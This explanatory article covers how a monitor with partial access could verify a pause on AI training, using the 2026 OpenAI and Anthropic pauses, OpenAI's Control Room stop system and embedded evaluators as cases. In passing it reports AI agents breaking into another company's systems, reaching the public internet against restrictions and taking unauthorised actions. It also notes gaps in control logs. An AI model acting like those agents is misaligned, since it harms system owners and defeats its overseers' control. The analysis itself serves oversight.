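# Verifying a pause on AI training when the monitor has only partial access

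## What a training pause is and what a monitor has to establish

A training pause is a commitment by an AI company or a government to stop a specified kind of AI training, at specified places, for a specified time. Companies announced their own pauses in 2026, and researchers have drafted treaties under which states would halt training together. The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that a treaty would need checking because a state may refuse to hold back its own AI development if it cannot trust its rivals to do the same. The monitor is the body that gathers and reports evidence on whether the company or government is keeping its commitment. Few monitors will see everything. What a monitor can honestly certify depends on the exact wording of the commitment and on which facts it could check for itself.

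### How developers train a model

A frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, is a large neural network. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a vast set of numbers that determine how strongly each part of the network affects the next. During training, software repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error in the output and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, divides training into stages. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio. This takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, either graphics processing units (GPUs) or tensor processing units (TPUs). Post-training then refines the model. It includes fine-tuning on smaller, selected datasets and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs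 and penalises bad ones. Training often continues after a model's release because developers keep fine-tuning it.

All of these jobs change a model's weights, so each counts here as a training run. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since early 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. A pause on pre-training alone would still allow developers to use both.

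Analysts usually measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Because chips differ in speed, they often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same combined computing speed. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Suppose 10,000 H100s train for 90 days at an average of 40 per cent of that peak. The total is 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds, or roughly 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Twice as many chips would reach the same total in 45 days. A monitor that has counted the chips but does not know how long they ran, or at what fraction of their peak speed, can therefore put only an upper limit on the size of a run.

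Inference, the running of a finished model to produce outputs, uses the same hardware as training, and both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change, and a step that updates the weights. Reinforcement learning is even harder to tell apart from inference, because the model has to produce outputs before they can be scored, and producing them is the same computation as inference.

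MIRI's *Summary* of verification methods concludes that a promise to use chips only for inference needs a check, because most chips that run AI models can also train them. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from advanced AI.) With the algorithms of 2025, training needed much faster connections between chips than inference did. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), therefore suggests that slow network cables could confine a cluster to inference. It is uncertain how long that will hold, since developers keep improving methods for spreading one training run over distant sites.

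### Four undertakings

The word "pause" doesn't specify what has to stop. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI reported in August 2026 a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models. At the time of the report, its largest planned run was still on hold and smaller-scale training continued, and it had also suspended some inference in its research clusters. A monitor needs an agreement that states which activities must stop. Four basic commitments cover most proposals, and different evidence would show a breach of each.

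| Undertaking | Contradicted by | Consistent with |
|---|---|---|
| Full shutdown of named hardware | Any computation on a listed chip, such as a rack drawing its working power | Activity on chips outside the list |
| Ban on training, inference allowed | Any job that changes weights; a model whose weights date from the pause | Busy chips and high power use |
| Cap on run size | A run whose total compute exceeds the cap, even if the developer split it into parts | Training below the cap |
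| Withdrawal of chips from a place or a use | A listed chip still in the place or use it should have left | The same chip at work elsewhere, unless the text forbids it |

A shutdown is the easiest to monitor, because no permitted activity on the listed hardware looks like a violation. It is also the most disruptive, since customers lose the services those chips provide. If inference may continue, the monitor has to distinguish it from training on machines that run day and night. The treaty draft still says that detecting the creation of a new AI is much easier than showing that an existing one performs no dangerous tasks.

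To check a cap on training compute, a monitor has to keep a running total, because compute builds up over weeks and no single moment of activity can breach the cap. A developer could also stop a run just below the limit, save the weights and continue training them under a new name. The cap therefore has to count the compute already used to produce any weights that a run starts from. A compute limit may also fail to capture the danger. Baker and colleagues point out that a rule of the form "fewer than X FLOP" may miss the capabilities that policymakers care about, and that better algorithms let a developer do more with the same compute each year.

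Withdrawing chips from a site changes where they are and only indirectly affects what they compute. A count at the old site can show that the chips have left but not where they went, so withdrawal works best with a named destination and a second count there. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of proposals for verifying and enforcing AI agreements, describes a control regime of this kind that begins by gathering chips into monitored facilities. Inspectors and devices there can catch forbidden work as it runs, and later audits can expose false declarations.

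### Why a halt is hard to prove

To verify a training pause, a monitor has to establish that no forbidden training happened at any place the pause covers, at any time while it lasted. One confirmed sighting of such training would disprove this, but no single observation can prove it. An inspector who visits forty data centres and finds them idle has evidence only about those sites at the times of the visits. The evidence grows only as it covers more places and more hours, or as seals and cameras preserve continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record between visits.

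Nuclear inspectors have worked under this limit for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2022) acknowledges in its *Safeguards Glossary* that absolute assurance is impossible and aims instead for "credible assurances".

The claim that training has halted combines two claims, that no training ran at the declared sites and that there are no other sites. A declaration is the monitored party's own statement of its sites, chips or workloads. It is correct if what it states about the listed sites is true, including that no training ran there, so a secret run inside a listed data centre makes it incorrect. It is complete if it lists every site the undertaking covers, so a secret data centre makes it incomplete.

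Baker and colleagues define completeness slightly differently. Their scheme requires developers to declare individual workloads as well as clusters, so they count an unlisted job in a listed cluster as a gap in completeness. Their breakdown is still useful for a pause because it separates three ways to cheat: falsely describing a declared job, running an undeclared job on declared chips, and using undeclared chips. The first two happen at sites the monitor knows about.

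Most of the technical literature starts from sites the monitor already knows about. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, considers how an operator could prove that no undeclared workload ran on a particular cluster. Even a perfect proof would reveal nothing about a cluster the monitor doesn't know exists. The IAEA, whose inspections once concentrated on declared facilities, learned this when undeclared material and activities were found at undeclared locations in some states. In 1993 it began a programme to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct, which led to a new model agreement, the Additional Protocol, in 1997.

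Evidence for completeness comes instead from satellite images, whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Chip records also let checks at declared sites count as evidence of completeness. If a monitor knows how many chips a company has acquired and finds all of them at the declared sites, a hidden site is less likely. MIRI recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, partly because so few firms supply advanced chips that the supply chain is easier to secure.

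### Kinds of partial access

A monitor's access can fall short in place, in time, in the type of data it receives and in its freedom to publish.

The most familiar limits on a monitor's access are limits of place. The draft treaty would let the intensity of monitoring vary between chip clusters, with closer attention to large data centres that once trained frontier models, so a monitor would know some sites much better than others. Access can also be limited in time. MIRI describes verifiers who temporarily enter a data centre, sample its workloads and learn which patterns of power use and network traffic go with innocent use. After they leave, they rely on outside measurements and on the assumption that those patterns still hold.

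Some monitors have permanent access to a single type of data. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* discusses tamper-detecting power meters and bandwidth monitors that developers could add to existing chips. These devices can measure how much energy a chip uses and how it communicates, but not what it computes. A current sensor likewise has to distinguish training from inference without access to the code, which is why the measurements in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) include training concealed within declared inference.

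A monitor may also know more than it can publish. Baker and colleagues propose testing a developer's models, data and code on secure computers that both sides trust. Only a small amount of information, such as a verdict of compliance, could leave these computers. This would protect trade secrets, but readers of the verdict would have to trust the test because they could not examine the evidence behind it.

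### Four grades for a monitor's statements

Because the monitor's access is uneven, a report that mixes what the monitor measured with what the company told it will mislead readers. The monitor can give each statement in its report one of four grades. The grades are working labels for this reference, and no agency uses them as an official set.

- Confirmed observation: the monitor saw or measured it, with means the monitored party does not control.
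- Deduction: the monitor concluded it from confirmed observations together with assumptions that it states.
- Unverified claim: the company or a third party stated it, and the monitor passes it on without having checked it.
- Unknown: the monitor has neither evidence nor a statement from anyone.

Suppose a monitor has to establish that a company stopped training on 1 March. The company has declared three data centres, and the monitor has its own power meters at one of them. The monitor's confirmed observation is that power use there fell from its working level to near idle on the evening of 1 March and has stayed there. The monitor may deduce that no large training run has used this data centre since, assuming that the meters cover every power line into the building and that the remaining power is too low for a large run. A small fine-tuning job on a few chips might still run on the remaining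 power.

The meters do not show whether the work that ended on 1 March was training or inference. The company says that it was training and that the other two data centres stopped on the same day, but both are unverified claims. It is also unknown whether the company rents chips from a cloud provider under another firm's name. The original sentence covers all training across the whole company, so its overall grade is only "unverified claim", even though one part of the evidence for it is very good.

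If a company hands over a log showing no training jobs after 1 March, the monitor has confirmed only that it received such a log. The contents remain unverified until the monitor has tested them against evidence the company does not control. The UN Scientific Advisory Board likewise judges that self-reporting in general does not replace external oversight.

Grades can also change. An inspection may turn a claim into a confirmed observation, and a deduction loses its grade if one of its assumptions turns out to be false.

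### Detection probability and false alarms

The absence of an alarm is stronger evidence of compliance when the monitor was more likely to notice a violation. Detection probability is the chance that a violation triggers an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the chance that lawful activity triggers one.

The IAEA's detection probability combines the chance that a check falls on the right item with the chance that the measurement then detects the problem. If a company hides a training run at one of its declared sites, a monitor that visits a random half of the sites and recognises 80% of the hidden runs it encounters has a 40% chance of catching it. Better instruments alone could raise that chance to at most 50%, so the monitor would have to visit more sites to go higher.

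A monitor also has to limit false alarms. The IAEA generally sets their probability at a small value, such as 1 per cent. Even that rate could be a burden at a busy data centre. If a site runs a thousand lawful jobs a day, a test that wrongly flags 1 per cent of them produces about ten false alarms a day. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but let more real violations through. For doubtful cases, Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then moving to a focused investigation and finally a temporary stop of the cluster concerned.

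Neither figure means much unless the monitor specifies how large a violation it is trying to detect. A method that reliably exposes a three-month run on 10,000 chips may miss a weekend of fine-tuning on 50 chips. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to violations that use thousands of high-end chips over several months, partly because smaller ones are hard to separate from statistical noise.

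The two halves of a halt also have separate detection probabilities. Averaging them would be a mistake because a developer set on cheating will choose the route with the lowest chance of discovery. Baker and colleagues therefore treat a whole scheme as roughly as strong as its weakest part. If a monitor would catch 95 per cent of hidden runs at declared sites and 20 per cent of those at undeclared ones, its detection probability for the halt is about 20 per cent. They caution that this rule ignores small violations spread over several routes, which could be easier or harder to detect than one large violation.

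## The training pauses OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, each paused part of their AI training in 2026. No treaty required this, and almost everything the public knows about the pauses comes from the two companies. The pauses therefore show how much an outsider can establish from a company's statements alone.

### What stopped, and when

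OpenAI made the first announcement on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In July, OpenAI models under test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI also suspected that Astra, an unreleased model, had critical cyberattack abilities. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning covered only "our latest models intended for deployment". OpenAI gave no start date for its largest planned run, which remained on hold.

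OpenAI had added two other restrictions. Immediately after the July incident, it suspended inference in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then readmitted workloads one by one. On 7 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it also paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. By 18 August, some Astra training met those requirements and was running, but many other Astra workloads were still on hold. Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

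OpenAI did not reply when Reuters asked when the pause began, according to the agency's report in The Standard. If the pause lasted two weeks and was over by 18 August, it started no later than 4 August.

Anthropic disclosed its own pause on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), after Claude models had taken unauthorised actions on real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It had paused "higher-risk" reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of practice tasks with a way of scoring the model's attempts, for "several weeks" for unreleased models. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the time of the announcement, but some environments still needed a manual review or updated monitoring software. Anthropic had also paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its internal ones, but both had restarted.

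Anthropic gave no exact dates either. It described the pause as one of the changes of the past month, so if "several weeks" means at least three, the pause was under way in mid-August. On 14 August, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if developers followed the safeguards in its latest report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That statement is compatible with the pause, because a company can pause some environments without believing that a wider halt is necessary. But a reader in mid-August would have had no reason to suspect that Anthropic had paused anything, so the lack of an announcement is poor evidence that training is continuing as usual.

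OpenAI's second pause came after an agent in training reached the public internet on 20 September, in violation of the company's restrictions. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. A model uses tools when it acts through other software, for example by running code. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, OpenAI would lift the pause once it had confirmed that the security gap was closed and tested its systems further. OpenAI also said it would never resume training the model involved.

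OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That count puts the start of the pause on 20 September, the day of the incident. But the Associated Press dated the decision to halt development to Friday, 25 September, in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites*. If both dates are right, the wider pause lasted about six days, and OpenAI's count includes five days when only the affected run had stopped. Press reports can also introduce errors. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, possibly a typo for 20 September.

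### What would have counted as a breach

The table applies the companies' wording to five activities that a monitor might have found. "Allowed" means only that the pause in that column did not cover the activity. OpenAI's separate security restrictions might still have prohibited it.

| Activity | OpenAI's two-week pause | Anthropic's pause | OpenAI's September pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training a new model | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear |
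| Reinforcement learning on a new model due for release | Breach | Breach only in a higher-risk environment | Breach if the model is among the most capable and uses tools |
| Reinforcement learning on a model meant only for research | Allowed | Unclear | Breach if the model is among the most capable and uses tools |
| Evaluation of an unreleased model with tools | Allowed | Breach only for cybersecurity evaluations, until they resumed | Breach if the model is among the most capable |
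| Serving customers | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear |

Under OpenAI's summer wording, the same training job could break the pause or comply with it, depending on whether the company meant to release the model. A monitor can't observe that intention, and OpenAI could change its plans after training the model. The hold on the "largest planned" run is also hard to verify because OpenAI gave no figure for the run's compute. An outsider could not tell whether a somewhat smaller run was a permitted alternative or most of the same project under another name.

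The September wording leaves it unclear whether pre-training stopped. If "with tool-use" applies only to inference, OpenAI stopped all training of its most capable models, including pre-training. If it applies to the whole list, pre-training could continue, because a model in pre-training learns from fixed data and uses no tools. OpenAI's October announcement listed only reinforcement learning and internal inference as resuming. This is consistent with pre-training having continued and suggests that customers kept their access, but it confirms neither.

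Anthropic's pause depended on how the company itself classified environments. A reinforcement learning run usually draws on many environments, so a developer can remove the risky ones and keep training. An outsider would need Anthropic's list of higher-risk environments to tell a compliant run from a violation.

News reports sometimes described a wider pause than OpenAI had described. The Standard, for example, carried a Reuters report that OpenAI had paused training on Astra. A monitor relying on that statement would have treated any Astra training in August as a breach, although OpenAI had said publicly that some of it continued. Forlini writes that OpenAI's internal safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, had committed the company to pausing model development once a model reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI said only that Astra might have reached that threshold,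 so whether the continued training complied with the policy depends on how one interprets both the policy and OpenAI's statement.

### Grading the public statements

An outsider with no access to either company can grade the main public statements as follows.

| Statement | Grade |
|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic announced pauses on 18 and 31 August, in the words quoted above | Confirmed observation |
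| OpenAI did not tell Reuters when its two-week slowdown began | Confirmed observation by Reuters |
| OpenAI's two-week pause began by 4 August | Deduction, assuming the stated length is true and the pause had ended by 18 August |
| Anthropic's pause was under way on 14 August | Deduction, assuming it lasted at least three unbroken weeks within the stated month |
| OpenAI's wider September pause lasted about six days | Deduction, assuming the AP's date and OpenAI's resumption date are right |
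| OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks | Unverified claim |
| OpenAI's largest planned run was on hold on 18 August | Unverified claim |
| Anthropic paused its higher-risk environments, and most reinforcement learning later resumed | Unverified claim |
| OpenAI paused its most capable models in September and resumed on 1 October | Unverified claim |
| OpenAI will not resume training the model from the September incident | Unverified claim about future conduct |
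| The new security measures caused great cost and delay at OpenAI | Unverified claim |
| The exact start of the two summer pauses, the clusters involved and the change in total training compute | Unknown |

The confirmed observations cover only what the companies published and which questions they declined to answer, not any chips, training jobs or model weights. The deductions are also weaker than they look, because they help to date the pauses only if the companies told the truth about having paused.

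The last row matters most for anyone who wants a pause to slow AI development. Neither company said what happened to the chips that the paused jobs would have used. Each company may have left them idle or moved them to pre-training.

### Whether anyone checked

No outside body appears to have checked whether the training stopped. The reviews that the companies and reporters mention concern other subjects. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed to review Anthropic's incidents, and Redwood Research, another outside group, examined the behaviour of OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face breach, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

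METR and Redwood also tested OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review and reported new vulnerabilities on 22 October. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The review concerned how well OpenAI could watch and contain its agents, so even a perfect result would not have shown that a particular training run was idle in early August.

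Reviewers checking the summer pauses would have had to rely on records, because both companies announced them largely after the fact. Developers regularly save copies of a model's weights during training, so a reviewer could look for a gap in the dates of those copies, compare it with the log of jobs on the cluster and interview the engineers who ran them. Evaluators with staff-like access might do this if the terms of their access covered it. The September pause became public while it was still in force, but by the AP's dating, inspectors would have had less than a week to examine it.

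### Control Room

On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system that tracks research jobs and can cut off their access to the company's models. Raj (2026) explains how it works in *Stopped in 35 secs*. When a researcher starts a job, the job's code requests a unique identifier, which it then sends with every request for model output. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission. If a monitoring system or a researcher has ended the job, the engine rejects the request. Jobs that use a model as an agent also need an approved safety case, a written argument that the safeguards are adequate.

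OpenAI says the last output comes at most 35 seconds after a stop instruction. The delay occurs because the system briefly stores recent permissions to handle the volume of requests. The figure excludes the time needed to notice a problem and decide to act. In the September incident, staff stopped the run manually two and a half hours after an alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. If Control Room itself fails, the engine refuses all requests. At launch this rule covered research on frontier models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

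A monitor could use Control Room's records to check a pause. A complete log would show which jobs requested model output, when they did so and when OpenAI withdrew permission. Reinforcement learning can't continue for long without new model output, so a real pause should appear in the log as a period with no approved requests from the paused jobs. The monitor could then ask about any job that started during the pause and request its safety case.

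The log would still miss some training. Pre-training and ordinary fine-tuning use fixed data, so they can change a model's weights without requesting any output through the inference engine. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that a job's underlying process can keep running after the job loses permission. So, in principle, a refused reinforcement learning job could go on updating weights for a while with outputs it had already collected.

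The log's main weakness as evidence is that OpenAI controls every part of it. The company issues the identifiers, runs the engine that checks them and keeps the records, so it could leave out a job or change an entry before an outsider saw it. The Insider reports that OpenAI constantly checks for models running outside the system. That is the right way to test whether the log is complete, but OpenAI runs the checks itself. According to CIOL, the company had published no independent test results and no count of the jobs it had stopped.

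The log would therefore remain an unverified claim, but its detail would make a false version harder to maintain, because each entry would have to match power use, saved weights and staff members' memories. Handing over a digital fingerprint of the log each day could stop OpenAI from changing it later unnoticed, but would not reveal a job that was never logged.

### How much an announcement is worth

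Employees are probably the best reason to believe the companies. The engineers who run reinforcement learning would notice if their jobs continued during a supposed pause, and many people at both firms want slower development. Nolan reports that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier AI if necessary. If an announcement had been false, colleagues with a strong motive to expose it would have had to stay silent. Employees are less able to catch a false claim when the announcement is vague, since an engineer who sees one busy cluster may not know whether the pause covered it.

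Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public. Under US securities law, a company that misleads investors about an important fact risks lawsuits and penalties. The risk is greatest for specific statements, such as the two-week length or the 1 October restart. It is much smaller for a phrase like "higher-risk environments", because a company can defend it under several readings.

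The companies also published embarrassing facts that they would probably have left out of a purely promotional account. Anthropic admitted in the same post that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed valid warnings about flawed training environments, and OpenAI conceded in September that a central assumption of its safety case had failed.

Pausing reinforcement learning sets a company back against its rivals, so a real pause shows some commitment. But that setback also gives a company a reason to announce a pause and quietly keep training, which makes it weaker evidence of a real pause than it seems. The compute figure OpenAI published is for its new monitoring, which uses about 20 per cent as much compute as the inference it covers. The company did not say how much of its total compute it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.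 If the share were a tenth, monitoring would add 2 per cent to the total, and if it were half, 10 per cent.

The coming share offerings also gave both companies a reason to look responsible. Nolan describes them as competing to appear the most attentive to safety without slowing down enough to lose customers. A narrow pause suits that aim. OpenAI used its two weeks to strengthen its research environments, work that might have interrupted training anyway. Anthropic said its pauses gave it time to deploy real-time monitoring, as Mills and Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. The announcements can be true even if the pauses barely delayed the next models.

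The specific claims are probably true, because many employees could have contradicted them and the companies had chosen scopes they could accept. The same evidence gives almost no support to the broader idea that either company stopped developing frontier AI, and neither company claimed that it had. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

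The announcement of a pause is least useful to a competitor deciding whether to stop its own training, because it needs to know whether the pause is still in force. OpenAI disclosed on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October. A rival that had paused in response and waited for OpenAI to announce any change would have paused alone for three weeks.

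## Independent evaluators working inside AI companies

A monitor working in OpenAI's offices could have learned of the October restart on the day it happened. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting outside evaluators to their offices to study the risks of AI models and the quality of the companies' safeguards. The terms of their access show what a monitor inside a company could see and publish, although neither company invited them to verify a pause.

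### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR. Six METR employees received office space, company hardware and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

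The team can't see customer data or privileged exchanges with lawyers, and it usually can't see the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak, since the evaluators may also work for other companies.

METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic can demand redactions, but only in narrow categories agreed in advance. If METR thinks the redactions are excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted material.

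METR had less freedom under an earlier agreement, which let Anthropic veto publication and redact anything. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under that agreement. Anthropic made no redactions, but the three reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report, not the systems and records behind it.

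METR is so far the only evaluator with employee-like access. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, has Anthropic's lowest tier of access, where evaluators see only what the company chooses and need its consent to publish. Evaluators on a middle tier see more and publish under the same redaction rules as METR.

### OpenAI's terms

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee-like access" in September, but the agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, are narrower. OpenAI chose four organisations and gave each a defined subject. METR will examine alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce will spend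 six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work at OpenAI for four months. The team will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Its access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable.

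Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time.

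OpenAI can redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, and can ask for a delay in publication. Apollo also agreed to publish what it learns from employee interviews only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to a rule quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal.

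During a pause, this rule could suppress the most useful evidence. If an engineer told Apollo that a supposedly halted run was continuing, Apollo could not publish the claim without records to support it. Without those records, it could say only that OpenAI had declined to attest to something. But the rule also stops an evaluator from presenting an employee's account as a fact it has confirmed.

### METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic

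METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what evaluators can report after seeing a company's confidential data. It assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. The project began before the embedded programme and is separate from it, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

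The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment of Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, headcount and AI use. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026).

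The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers uncertainty in each model's score, but not METR's choice of models or method. Alternative choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

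Most of the team thought it "likely" that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, compared with the period between March 2024 and October 2025. METR added that it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. It was "confident" that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

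Applied to METR's work, the four grades separate the company's data from METR's conclusions.

| Statement | Grade |
|---|---|
| Anthropic gave METR scores for unreleased models | Confirmed observation |
| Those scores are accurate | Unverified claim; METR saw sample tasks and answers but did not run the models |
| Scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | Deduction, assuming the scores are accurate and METR's method suits them |
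| AI accounts for most of the acceleration | Deduction, based partly on evidence the public cannot see |
| Anthropic's best internal model makes staff about 12 times as productive | Unverified claim from informal staff polls |
| How Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety | Unknown |

According to Bot Mutiny, METR had planned to check the division of compute, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

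Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, a much broader right than it has over the embedded team's reports. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR that it made the cuts to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. McCandlish accepted that the cuts made the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give rivals a "roadmap".

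METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that readers had to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. A monitor of a pause should publish a similar table so that readers can see which conclusions depend on undisclosed evidence.

### The disagreement with Anthropic's August risk report

Brinsa notes that Anthropic's public risk report in August described AI as speeding up the company's research by a large amount, but less than a factor of two. METR could also read the private version, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that a total above 2 seemed plausible. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative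 than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research, contrary to the impression the public report gave.

Anthropic's public sentence may have been true. Its main problem was that it omitted how close the estimate was to 2 and how uncertain the company was. Only someone with both versions could notice this. An evaluator could compare public and private accounts of a pause in the same way. If a company announced that it had halted "frontier training" while an internal memo exempted several large runs, an evaluator with the memo could warn readers that the announcement was misleading.

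### What evaluators could certify about a halt

Suppose a company halts all training for 30 days but continues to serve customers, and six evaluators with METR's access have to verify the halt. They could search the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, at times they chose. They could also look for newly saved weights and ask engineers about any job they did not recognise. The company would have less chance to prepare a false record than if it handed over a finished log. But it would still run the scheduler, so the entries would need confirmation from something like an independent power meter.

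Compute records would help the evaluators look for missing jobs. For example, a company with 100,000 H100-equivalents would have 72 million chip-hours available over 30 days, which the evaluators could compare with the hours recorded for inference, maintenance and idle time. If the records left 5 per cent, or 3.6 million chip-hours, unexplained, that would be enough for about 5 × 10^24 FLOP at 40 per cent of an H100's peak speed. This is a sixth of the 90-day run on 10,000 chips calculated earlier. The evaluators could use this figure as an upper limit on training hidden in the gap, but it would not cover training that the company had recorded as inference.

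Checking for mislabelled jobs would be difficult without customer data. The evaluators might compare the recorded inference with the company's billing totals, but internal use of its models produces no customer bills. Anthropic describes compute and training information as commercially sensitive, and it had already withdrawn METR's planned check of how it divided its compute. An agreement to verify a pause would have to guarantee access to these records from the start.

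Interviews with engineers could reveal work that the records omit. The engineers' accounts would be unverified at first, but if several of them independently described the same cluster as idle and the saved weights were consistent with this, the evaluators could conclude that no large run had used it. Interviewing would be easier for METR's embedded team than for Apollo, which needs OpenAI's approval for many conversations.

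All these checks cover only the company where the evaluators work. A run on chips rented under another firm's name might not appear in the company's scheduler, though evaluators with access to the accounts could find it through contracts or payments. Evaluators at Anthropic would not learn whether a competitor had also paused. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, but it can't freely combine what its teams see. Its embedded team at Anthropic keeps its work from METR colleagues who collaborate with the company on other projects.

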